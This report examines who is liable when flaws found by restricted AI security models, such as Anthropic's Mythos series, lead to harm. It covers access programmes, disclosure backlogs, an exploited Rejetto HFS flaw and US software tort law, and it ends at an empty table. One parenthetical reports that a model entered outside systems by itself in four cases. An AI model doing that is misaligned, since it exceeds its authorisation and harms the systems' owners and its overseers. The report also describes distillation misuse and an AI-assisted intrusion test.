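# Liability for harm from software vulnerabilities found by restricted AI models

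## Who is involved when a restricted AI finds a software flaw?

Some AI models now find security flaws in software better than all but the most skilled human experts. Their developers consider the strongest of these models too dangerous to offer to everyone without limits, so they give full access only to people and organisations they have vetted. The aim is for users such as banks and browser makers to find and fix flaws in important software before criminals discover them.

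Thieves may steal a hospital's patient records through a flaw that someone with access to a restricted AI model already knew about. The patients had no part in the search for flaws. Liability law decides whether anyone besides the thieves must compensate the patients. The obvious candidates are the company that trained the model, the organisation that used it, and the business that supplied the flawed software. American and European law differ on this, and most of the relevant rules are older than the models.

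### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets an attacker do something its owner did not permit, such as reading private files. An exploit is code or a method that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability, and it protects only the users who install it.

In an early example, a model from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security that runs firewalls and other critical equipment. An attacker could crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the maintainers have since patched the flaw. A firewall is still vulnerable if its owner never installed the patch.

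Users are never protected as soon as a flaw is found, because several people have to act in turn. The finder must confirm that the flaw is real, work out who maintains the code and report it to them. The vendor must then reproduce the fault, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else. Finally, every user must install the fix, and many have good reasons to wait. A hospital, for example, cannot restart a ward's systems whenever an update arrives.

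Shared code leaves users exposed for longer. FFmpeg, a free tool for encoding and decoding video, is built into many other programs. Anthropic's model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. After FFmpeg's maintainers fix such a flaw, users of those other programs stay exposed until each program's supplier ships a new version.

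The usual way to manage the gap is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor or maintainer privately, allows time for a patch, and then publishes. Publication also creates a risk, since anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what was wrong. For flaws that still had no patch, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash of the details. A hash is a short string computed from a text. It doesn't reveal the text, but anyone who later sees the text can check that it matches. A court might one day find such a record useful, because it shows that the finder knew of the flaw by a certain date.

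In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them. Security experts made the same point to Todd in October, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. According to CyberScoop, a security news site, a joint report by the industry bodies the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP found that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

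### Project Glasswing and its successors

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave eleven launch partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model whose programming skill carried over to finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not release the model generally because it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous outputs. Most of the partners were large technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon's cloud business, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, and the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits,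 and the partners could scan open-source software as well as their own.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

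A week later Anthropic announced a second route, Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use with safeguards that block security work attackers could also use. Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), called the overall strategy "selective access" and pointed out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. The US government also intervened over the summer, using export controls to suspend all access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after officials approved, according to its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

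In August, Anthropic began letting customers of its Claude Security product use Mythos 5 to scan their code. Customers received a list of findings with suggested fixes but could not give the model their own instructions. The company argued in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access to the model. The arrangement lowers that risk, but it also means that people who have never used a restricted model directly can hold its findings.

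The current system dates from 6 October, when Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) justifies vetting on the grounds that the capabilities that let a security team find and fix a flaw "can also help a malicious actor exploit it". The scheme has three tiers, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* help page sets out who may join each.

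- Defense Access covers work such as incident response and checking whether a reported vulnerability is real. Individuals can apply as well as organisations. An independent bug hunter needs a paid subscription and a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access adds authorised break-in tests and the writing of exploits. Only organisations can apply, with up to 75 users each.
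- Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks, with up to 25 users per organisation. Anthropic reviews each new applicant together with the US government, and it is moving existing Glasswing members into this tier.

All three tiers include Claude Mythos 5.2, the newest model in the series in December 2026. On 30 November Anthropic also announced Mythos 5.2 for verified US public-sector security teams, in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). Mythos 5.2 and the generally available Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, so the restriction now consists of safeguards that Anthropic relaxes for people it has checked. Restricted access was limited to roughly 50 organisations in April, but by December it was available to anyone who passed the checks for a tier, including researchers working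 alone, who are unlikely to have the money to compensate a hospital's patients.

The general release of future models is less certain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect and block harmful requests (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

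OpenAI runs an equivalent programme, Daybreak, with two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models for tasks such as code review, and Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. OpenAI released the newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November 2026 and requires separate approval for it even within Daybreak Red. Google's Fairwind programme offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual cyber guardrails, according to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm about AI-driven cyber*.

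These programmes are large enough that liability is a practical question. Glasswing partners alone found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to an Anthropic survey cited in Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

### The parties

The model developer trains the AI model and decides who may use it. An access holder is an organisation, or since October an individual, that the developer has given access. A developer that searches for flaws itself is also an access holder, as Anthropic is when it scans open-source code. The vendor, which EU law calls the "manufacturer", supplies the flawed software commercially. Open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, often has no vendor, only a maintainer, a person or group that looks after the code, often unpaid. The operator runs the software and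 must install the patch. The attacker exploits the flaw. The third party is a person or firm that is harmed through the flaw but neither helped to find it nor supplied the software. This includes an operator that loses its own money through the flaw.

| Party | What it knows | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How well the model finds flaws; who has access; often, from stored prompts and answers, what they found | Whom to admit, which requests to block, when to withdraw access |
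| Access holder | The flaw, often before anyone else; sometimes a working exploit | Whom to tell and how soon; how securely to keep the findings |
| Vendor or maintainer | How the code works; the flaw, once somebody reports it | The quality of the code; the patch and its timing |
| Operator | Which software it runs, though not always completely; the flaw, once it is public | When to install the patch; backups and other defences |
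| Attacker | The flaw, through its own search, theft or the study of a patch | Whether to attack, and whom |
| Third party | Usually nothing until the damage appears | Very little |

The developer's knowledge of findings varies more than the table can show. Anthropic keeps Mythos prompts and answers for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse, but some customers are exempt. A developer that has stored a finding may still not have read it.

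One company can also fill several of these roles. When Microsoft scans Windows, it is both access holder and vendor, and it can write the patch itself. When a bank scans an open-source library that it depends on, the bank knows about the flaw but a volunteer elsewhere has to fix it. The second case is harder for the law because the bank and the volunteer are strangers who may have no contract with each other. The programme's terms on what an access holder must pass on therefore matter a good deal.

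### Three legal ideas

A third party usually has no contract with anyone in the table except perhaps the operator, so its claim rests mainly on tort law, the rules on when one person must compensate another for harm outside any contract.

Negligence is the most common basis for such a claim. To succeed, the injured person has to prove all four of its elements. For example, a supermarket may be negligent if a jar of oil breaks and the staff leave the spill for an hour.

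1. Duty: the shop owes its customers reasonable care to keep the floor safe.
2. Breach: a careful shop would have cleaned up the oil well within the hour.
3. Causation: a customer slips on the oil. If she had tripped over her own shoelace beside the spill, the shop would owe her nothing.
4. Damage: she breaks her wrist and loses a month's wages.

With software, each element of negligence is open to argument. It is far from settled that a company that merely discovers a flaw in someone else's product owes any duty to that product's users. Causation is difficult to establish because a criminal's deliberate act stands between the careless conduct and the loss. Courts sometimes treat such an act as breaking the chain of causation, and sometimes hold that the duty existed to guard against it.

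Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove carelessness. If the handle of a new kettle snaps off and the boiling water scalds the buyer, the manufacturer may have to pay even if it took every reasonable care in testing its kettles. The buyer still has to prove that the kettle was defective and that the defect caused the burn. This makes the claim much easier to prove, because the manufacturer usually holds the evidence about how much care it took.

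Under joint and several liability, an injured person can collect the whole loss from any one of the parties liable for it. Suppose two speeding drivers collide and injure a cyclist, whose losses come to $100,000. The court finds one driver 80 per cent responsible and the other 20 per cent, and the first has no insurance or savings. The cyclist can collect the whole $100,000 from the second driver, who may then try to recover $80,000 from the first and will probably fail. Under the opposite rule, several liability, the second driver pays $20,000 and the cyclist goes without the rest. Many American states have limited joint and several liability because it can make a party that did little wrong pay nearly all of a loss.

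### Why the attacker seldom pays

The attacker is the only party in the table who meant to hurt anyone, and on any ordinary view of blame bears the largest share. Yet the victim can almost never collect that share. Attackers hide their identities, and those whom investigators identify often live in countries that will not enforce a foreign judgment. Some work for governments, which state immunity generally protects from suits in other countries' courts. In 2019 a federal judge in New York dismissed the Democratic National Committee's claim against Russia over the hacking of its computers because of this immunity. Criminals whom the police catch have often already spent the money.

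Anthropic puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime at perhaps $500 billion a year, though it warns that the figure is hard to estimate. Any part of a loss that the attacker does not pay either stays with the victim or shifts to a party that was much less at fault, if at fault at all, such as a vendor that shipped careless code, an access holder that reported a flaw late, or a developer that gave the wrong customer access to its model. Each of these parties can argue, with some justification, that a criminal did the damage and that someone else was better placed to prevent it.

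## How can a flaw found this way end in harm to a stranger?

When a restricted model finds a flaw in a hospital's software, the discovery itself does not harm patients. Harm can come later if an attacker learns of the flaw before the hospital's copy is fixed. That can happen in four ways. Attackers may target users who have not installed an available patch. A maintainer may never write a patch, leaving the flaw for someone else to find. The organisation that found the flaw may tell nobody. Or outsiders may get access to the model or steal its findings.

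Attackers have already used a flaw found with a restricted model to break into a server that lacked the patch. For the other three ways, the evidence so far consists mostly of backlogs and near misses, and harm to a stranger is still a fear. (A model can also enter outside systems by itself, as Anthropic's had done in four cases by September, according to Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*.)

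### Attackers strike after the patch

Rejetto HFS is a small open-source program for sharing files over the web. In 2026 Zach Hanley, a researcher at the security firm Horizon3.ai, used Anthropic's Mythos model to find a critical flaw in it. Anyone who could reach an unpatched server over the internet could take it over without a password. VulnCheck, a firm that tracks vulnerabilities, credits Hanley "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research" in its advisory, *Rejetto HFS &lt; 3.2.1 Session Forgery via Predictable Signing Key*. Anthropic therefore seems to have had some part in the search besides supplying the model, and a claimant's lawyer would want to know how large a part.

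The disclosure went much as it should. The maintainer released a patched version in July, and the flaw was in the US government's public catalogue from 13 July, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-61500 Detail* (2026). Hanley published his technical account on 30 September. The next day VulnCheck detected attempts to exploit the flaw, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Target Rejetto HFS Flaw That Enables Admin Session Forgery and RCE* (2026).

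Hanley's account may not have prompted the attacks. The Hacker News credits the public attack code to another researcher, Alejandro Ramos, who released it in late September. But KBY Technologies' *Rejetto HFS CVE-2026-61500 on CISA KEV* (2026) reports that Horizon3 released attack code with its write-up. Anyone blaming publication for an attack would first have to establish who published what.

VulnCheck described the early attempts as small-scale reconnaissance from a single Chinese internet address against decoy machines that the firm runs to attract attackers. It also said the attacker was targeting real vulnerable servers in the United States.

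A more serious case emerged in late November. GreyNoise, a firm that monitors attacks through a worldwide network of sensors, described a campaign against Check Point management servers, which organisations use to control their firewalls. The campaign hit at least 22 organisations between 17 October and 2 November, according to GreyNoise's *An Active Intrusion Campaign Against Check Point Security Management Servers* (2026). In early October the same attackers had used the Rejetto flaw to take over an HFS server. They then used it as a relay to steal data from 24 Check Point machines, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise 24 Check Point Management Servers in Suspected AI-Driven Attack Campaign* (2026).

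The evidence suggests that the theft of firewall secrets from 22 organisations did not depend on a flaw found with Mythos. GreyNoise found that the attackers were inside the Check Point servers before they took over the HFS server. Check Point says they used a different flaw, one it had disclosed in July, according to ThreatRoundup's *GT13 Spent Weeks Inside Check Point Firewall Managers at 22 Orgs* (2026). The HFS server did help them collect the data by acting as a relay, but they used 99 internet addresses, most of them disposable, so they could probably have replaced it within the hour. Courts usually begin with causation by asking whether the loss would have happened anyway, and here it very likely would have.

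Any owner of the HFS server would have a better claim to be a victim of the Rejetto flaw, but the published accounts do not name one. GreyNoise, which watched this campaign through the hijacked server, collects evidence by luring attackers to machines that it manages. The server may have been one of these decoys, in which case the takeover caused no loss. By early December, no loss figure or lawsuit over the flaw had come to light.

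On 30 November CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, nevertheless added the flaw to its list of those known to be exploited and set federal civilian agencies a deadline of 3 December, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit Rejetto HFS to Target Check Point Servers* (2026). CISA does not identify the attackers or count the victims. Its listing came two months after VulnCheck's first sighting, so an operator that waited for it before patching would have left the flaw open during those two months.

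The operator was best placed to prevent the takeover, because the update had been available since July. KBY Technologies cites a count of only about 100 HFS servers exposed to the open internet. KBY thinks such a server is often set up as a quick way to hand files to a contractor, then left unattended on a spare PC for years. This is a guess, but it fits the Check Point campaign, in which the attackers also tried flaws from 2021 in Microsoft Exchange and VMware software. That would be a waste of effort unless some users were still five years behind.

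Large operators can have the opposite problem, with more patches than they can safely install. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws Mythos had found, and notes a run of outages that suggests hurried patches are breaking things. It also quotes a warning attributed to Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, that there "won't be enough time to patch critical infrastructure". If he said that, Anthropic would struggle to argue in court that it could not have foreseen late patching.

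The people who publish technical details also have some control. Publication helps defenders test their systems, but it also saves attackers some work. Hanley waited 79 days after the flaw's public entry. Garrity reports in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic's policy is generally to wait 45 days after a patch before giving full details, so by that standard Hanley was patient. Waiting longer would have helped only operators who were still about to install the patch, and after eleven weeks there cannot have been many.

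### The maintainer never patches it

The best evidence on unpatched flaws is Anthropic's running count of what its models find in open-source software. The figures below come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026) as of 2 November 2026, and the definitions come partly from its *About this dashboard* (2026).

| Stage | Findings | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Every suspected flaw, before anyone checks it |
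| Reviewed | 6,376 | Findings that six outside security firms examined |
| Confirmed | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) | Real flaws, including duplicates and some that the maintainer is unlikely to fix |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087, in 680 projects | 1,862 after outside review; 3,225 sent directly, which may include false alarms |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports to which the maintainer has replied |
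| Patched | 629 | Fixes that the maintainer has released, whether or not users have installed them |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, leaving roughly 4,450 with no known patch. That figure overstates the danger because some reports are mistaken, others describe minor flaws, and many were recent. Anthropic calls patches a lagging indicator. But in about 1,450 cases, the maintainer had not yet replied.

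While a flaw stays unpatched, anyone else who looks hard enough may find it. Another firm, AISLE, found a flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library that much other software relies on, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported the same flaw. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, also noticed several entries in Anthropic's records where the patch seemed to predate the report. These rediscoveries were harmless because the other finder was friendly, but they show that separate searches can arrive at the same flaw within a short time. Criminals now search with AI as well, and the attackers GreyNoise described appear to have automated both their scanning and their break-ins.

 

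The maintainer could prevent the harm by writing a patch, but many maintainers are volunteers, and an average of seven or eight new reports per project is a lot of unpaid work. Most of Anthropic's reports also went out without outside review, sometimes at the maintainer's request. It is hard to call a volunteer careless for being slow to act on a report that may be a false alarm. The finder can do more by checking the flaw first, ranking its severity and sending a proposed fix with the report. Companies that build the open-source code into products they sell could also write the patch themselves, if someone tells them about the flaw.

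Anthropic's policy is to aim to publish details of a flaw after 90 days even if no patch exists, with extensions for maintainers who are making progress. Publication lets operators switch off or shield the faulty program, which they can't do if they don't know about the flaw, but it also tells attackers where to look. Garrity identified ten findings that were still secret after the 90-day limit. It is hard to tell whether the delay made anyone safer, and a claimant could cite a finder's failure to follow its own published rule.

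In his review, written about three weeks after the dashboard opened, Garrity also objected that Anthropic had announced 88 published security advisories while its public ledger showed only 27 fixed findings. Anthropic had by then sent maintainers 1,596 of 23,019 candidates in roughly 60 days, and he estimated that sending them all would take about 2.4 years at that pace. By November, the count of candidates had risen by about 15,000 and the count of reports by about 3,500. Part of that gap arose because Anthropic stopped counting many duplicate reports in November.

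*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports a later count by VulnCheck of 217 findings marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. The total of 5,083 nearly matches the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic says maintainers have been told about, but Anthropic counts 629 as fixed.

Anthropic's count of patched flaws is probably higher than VulnCheck's because Anthropic counts every patch it knows of, while outsiders depend on the ledger. Anthropic reveals a flaw's identity and project there only when the disclosure window closes, often weeks after the patch. A flaw patched in October could therefore be among Anthropic's 629 but not VulnCheck's 217. If this explanation is right, the gap should shrink as the windows close, but for now outsiders have to trust Anthropic about some 400 fixes. By either count, most of the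 reported flaws remain unpatched.

### The finder tells nobody

Suppose a bank uses a restricted model to scan an open-source library, finds a serious flaw and repairs its own copy without reporting the flaw. Six months later, criminals find the same flaw and use it to attack a hospital. The bank did nothing to the hospital, which will probably never learn that the bank knew about the flaw.

An access holder may keep quiet about a flaw for ordinary reasons. Reporting takes staff time and can reveal which software the organisation runs. The legal department may also worry that a report will be used against the company later. A less innocent access holder, such as an intelligence agency, might want to keep the flaw for its own use.

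No case of deliberate silence about a restricted model's findings is on record, but successful silence would leave no trace. Anthropic does admit to silence for lack of capacity, writing that it and its partner firms have confirmed many flaws that they have not yet reported to maintainers. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after outside review. The difference, about 4,100, is an upper limit on the number of significant flaws left unreported, because it includes duplicates and minor flaws, and some may have reached maintainers by the direct route.

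Anthropic leaves evidence of what it knew, because its ledger holds 7,349 dated hashes, including some for flaws it has not yet reported. The dashboard covers only Anthropic's own search of open-source code. The Glasswing partners' 129,000 verified vulnerabilities have no comparable public record, so a victim would have to get the evidence from the partner itself or from the prompts the developer stored.

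Only the access holder can be sure of preventing this harm. The developer could help by making prompt reporting a condition of access and checking that it happens. Until someone tells them about the flaw, the maintainer, the vendor and the operator can only take general precautions, such as writing good code and keeping backups.

### Outsiders get the model or its findings

A thief who steals a restricted model's findings can skip the search for flaws that a thief with access to the model would still have to do. For each finding, Anthropic records the flaw's location, the steps to reproduce it and a fingerprint of the file that demonstrates it. The outside review firms also receive details, as do the project's maintainers once Anthropic has reported the flaw. With 680 projects on the list, the secrecy of an unpatched flaw can depend on the security of a volunteer's email account.

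A developer's own defences can fail, as an incident in October 2026 showed. Researchers at a company called Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). They reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including Slack messages. Anthropic said that they did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, its source code or the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. It also said that its monitoring had picked up some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day. The incident harmed no third party that anyone has identified, but the researchers were friendly and reported the access, which a criminal group with the same tool would not have done.

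The main evidence on misuse of the models is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them used its weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only case that involved Fable or Mythos-class models was one of illicit distillation, which means training another model on the stronger model's answers. Distillation harms nobody directly, but it could give some of the stronger model's skill to a model whose owner doesn't vet users.

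The report is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic chose the cases it considered most notable and could include only operations it had detected. An intruder using a vetted customer's account might be hard to tell apart from the customer.

Both the developer and the access holder could prevent this kind of harm. The developer controls who gets an account and how well it guards stored prompts, while the access holder controls its passwords, its staff and its copies of the findings. Even customers who get only a list of findings have to guard it.

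### How many flaws attackers use

Most flaws never hurt anyone. According to Hendrix and Faler, the number of vulnerabilities made public in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) cites VulnCheck's finding that attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of them, a share that has held steady through the surge.

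On these figures, attackers would exploit about 1,400 of this year's flaws, up from fewer than 700 of last year's, because the total has doubled and the share they exploit has held steady. It is disputed whether break-ins have risen to match, and Hendrix and Faler note that the security firm Dataminr has questioned whether they have.

If attackers eventually use the same 1.4 per cent of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported by November, they will use about 70. This is a rough estimate at best. Anthropic gives priority to critical and high-severity flaws, which probably attract attackers more than the average flaw, but some of the affected programs have few users. The 1.4 per cent also leaves out attacks that nobody has noticed yet. VulnCheck, for example, first saw someone try to use the Rejetto flaw eleven weeks after it became public.

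## Why do software vendors seldom pay for insecure code in the United States?

When thieves steal a hospital's patient records through a software flaw, the hospital and its patients may sue the vendor, but American vendors usually win such cases before trial. Micah Musser concludes in *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (2025) that vendors face "essentially no liability" for purely financial harm, which includes the cost of a data breach or a ransom.

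Courts are more willing to hear claims for physical injury. They have allowed suits over a heart monitor that burned a patient's heart and a computer chip that made a truck stall in an intersection. But most attacks that exploit a vulnerability cause financial or privacy losses, and victims who sue over these losses face four obstacles.

### Licence terms

The hospital will have accepted a licence when it installed the software. Software licences commonly disclaim any promise about quality and limit what the vendor will pay if something goes wrong. Few customers can negotiate these terms, but courts routinely enforce them.

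In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court held that a man who bought a program on a CD had accepted the licence inside the box by using the program. The dispute was about copying a telephone database, but the ruling helped vendors generally because it upheld terms that buyers see only after paying.

A bug in Timberline's bidding software made the building firm Mortenson's offer for a construction project $1.95 million too low. In 2000, Washington State's Supreme Court enforced a licence clause that excluded such losses, although Timberline had already sent a corrected version of the software to some other customers.

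Few vendors expressly promise that their software is secure, because they can be sued for breaking the promise. Musser cites a 2008 review of the case law that found no reported decision clearly holding a software vendor in breach of an express warranty.

The patients never agreed to the licence, so it does not bind them. The next rule usually defeats their claim instead.

### Purely financial loss

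Under the economic loss rule, people have no general duty to avoid accidentally causing others purely financial loss. If a careless driver damages a bridge and the city closes it for a month, the driver must pay for the damage to the bridge, but a café that loses customers because of the closure generally gets nothing. Courts fear that a moment's inattention could otherwise lead to unlimited claims, and software adds to that fear because a flaw exists in every copy.

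Courts justify the economic loss rule differently when a customer sues its vendor, reasoning that the two could have dealt with the risk in their contract. The US Supreme Court took this view in 1986 in *East River*, a case about faulty ship turbines. This reasoning is circular for a software customer such as a hospital, because the rule sends it back to a contract whose licence terms already put the loss on the customer.

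In 2024, a federal court in California applied the rule to a negligence claim against Intel. Intel had found a vulnerability in some of its processors, and the patch slowed them by up to half. Customers sued, and the court dismissed the claim because it did not see damage to the computers as separate from damage to the processors inside them.

The economic loss rule varies from state to state. After criminals stole card data from the retailer Target, a federal judge in Minnesota considered the law of eleven states and found that in six of them the rule did not block the customers' claims at that early stage. Florida applies the rule only to product liability. A patient's chances may therefore depend on where the patient lives. Target also held its customers' data, and a software vendor that never did can argue that it is one step further removed from the harm.

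### Whether software is a product

Strict liability would help the hospital, but it applies to defective products, and American courts disagree about whether software is a product. EU legislation counts software as a product.

In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued over a program that New Jersey judges used to help decide which defendants to release before trial. A man released by a court killed her son days later. A federal appeals court rejected her claim, holding that the state's product liability law did not cover the program because it was neither a tangible object nor anything close to one.

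Claimants do better when the code controls a physical device, as in the truck and heart monitor cases. A few have also succeeded against pure software. In 2022 Georgia's Supreme Court let a claim proceed against Snapchat over a filter that displayed the user's speed, which the claimants said encouraged dangerous driving.

A hospital would probably lose even if it persuaded a court to call its software a product. Product liability law has its own version of the economic loss rule, which generally leaves financial losses to the contract. The Snapchat claimants had an advantage because their case involved a car crash, whereas data theft rarely causes physical harm.

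### The attacker's crime

The vendor's last argument is that the thieves caused the loss. Courts are reluctant to make manufacturers pay for crimes that others commit with their products. After the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, the buildings' owner sued the makers of the fertiliser the bombers used. A federal appeals court held in 1999 that the makers had no duty to design their fertiliser against such a use. Another court reached a similar result in a case about Tylenol capsules that somebody had poisoned.

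Courts sometimes hold a defendant liable for a crime someone else committed. In *Kline* (1970), a landlord in Washington, DC, knew about a series of assaults in the shared parts of the building and stopped employing a doorman anyway. When an intruder attacked a tenant, the court held the landlord liable and tied the duty closely to what the landlord already knew.

A federal judge applied similar reasoning in 2020 after a hacker took the data of about 100 million people from the bank Capital One. The judge let negligence claims go ahead, finding that whether the hacker had broken the chain of causation depended largely on whether the bank could have foreseen the attack. But the bank had collected the data itself, and software vendors rarely have such a direct link to the victims.

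*Kline* suggests that a claimant against a vendor would need to show more than that criminals found a flaw, since all software contains unknown flaws. A vendor that had ignored a report of the exact flaw would look more like the landlord in *Kline*, who knew about the assaults. The vendor could still rely on its licence and the economic loss rule, so winning on causation alone would not get the hospital its money.

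### Delta's case against CrowdStrike

The best-known test of these rules arose from a faulty update rather than an attack. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out the update, which crashed Windows computers around the world and caused losses of roughly $10 billion. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia court that October.

Delta says CrowdStrike released the update with almost no testing and sent it to everyone at once instead of in stages, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe allowed the airline to pursue a claim of gross negligence, meaning extreme carelessness. She relied on Delta's allegation that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error, according to The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled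 flights* (2025). This matters because courts in many states, including Georgia, will not enforce a clause that excuses gross negligence.

The judge also let Delta pursue a computer trespass claim alleging that CrowdStrike had changed Delta's machines without permission. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reports that she dismissed the product liability and deceptive practices claims. It also lists fraud among the dismissed claims, but The Star reports that a narrower fraud claim survived, about a promise not to install an unauthorised "back door".

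Delta has won very little so far. A Georgia judge may dismiss a claim at this stage only if it is certain to fail, which is an easier test for claimants than the federal one. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects to win outright or to see damages limited to "single-digit millions of dollars", out of the $500 million at stake. In March 2026 CrowdStrike said in *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its annual accounts, that discovery, the exchange of evidence, was still under way.

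The passengers stranded by the outage are closer to the hospital's patients, since they had no contract with CrowdStrike. They sued for negligence in a federal court in Texas, which dismissed the case in June 2025, ruling that the Airline Deregulation Act overrides such claims. The decision therefore offers little guidance on cases in other industries where the people harmed had no contract with the vendor. The passengers' appeal was still pending in March 2026.

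Some large customers may recover money out of court. In July 2026, United Airlines' insurer refused to cover the airline's losses from the CrowdStrike outage, telling a federal court in Illinois that third parties had already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. The insurer has a financial interest in making that claim. CrowdStrike says its settlement offers to customers are immaterial in amount and covered by its own insurance.

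CrowdStrike recorded about $178 million in expenses from the outage over two financial years, after insurance. That figure includes its legal bills and is under 2 per cent of the estimated worldwide loss. It excludes the extra products and services that CrowdStrike offered to retain customers, so the total cost to the company was higher.

### What regulators can do

Federal agencies can punish a company for poor security even when its victims cannot sue. In a 2015 case against the hotel group Wyndham, an appeals court accepted that the Federal Trade Commission can act against inadequate security as an unfair business practice.

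The Securities and Exchange Commission had less success against SolarWinds, a vendor whose software Russian hackers had used to break into its customers' networks. In 2024 a judge let the agency pursue claims that SolarWinds had made misleading statements about its security, but rejected the argument that existing law required any particular level of security. Neither kind of case compensates the people whose data the attackers took.

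### Washington's call for vendor liability

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to plan the country's defence against cyberattacks, proposed in 2020 that companies assembling finished software, hardware or firmware should be liable for attacks that exploit known vulnerabilities they have not patched.

The Biden administration made a broader proposal in its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, asking for a law that would establish "liability for software products and services". It argued that the market often rewards companies for selling vulnerable products and leaves the public to bear the losses. Commercial vendors would be responsible, not open-source developers.

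The strategy's plan included a safe harbour. A vendor that could prove it had followed a stated set of secure development practices would owe nothing, even if an attack succeeded. The list would most likely be based on the Secure Software Development Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. The framework covers, for example, protecting source code from tampering, reviewing code for flaws and responding to vulnerability reports.

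By December 2026 there was still no sign of the law the strategy had called for. Musser found in late 2025 that legislators had paid the idea little attention and the Trump administration had shown no particular interest in it. He thought it would probably take another prominent attack on the government to test that attitude.

The federal government has since loosened its security requirements for companies that sell it software. Under President Biden, these companies had to declare that they followed secure practices, and a false declaration could expose them to heavy penalties. In June 2025 President Trump revoked much of a January 2025 order that had added to these duties, and the White House criticised "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the general requirement for declarations and let each agency decide what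 to ask of its suppliers.

### Comparing the proposals

There are several competing ideas for a software liability law. *Design questions in the software liability debate* (Hamin, Brackett and colleagues, 2024), a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, surveyed 123 articles and broke the debate into separate choices. The four that matter most to a victim are who is covered, which standard applies, who may sue, and which harms count.

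The table applies those questions to five proposals. Jim Dempsey proposed one of them, and Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky another, in essays for the legal publication Lawfare. The table relies on Musser's descriptions of both.

| Proposal | Who is covered | Which standard | Who may sue | Which harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
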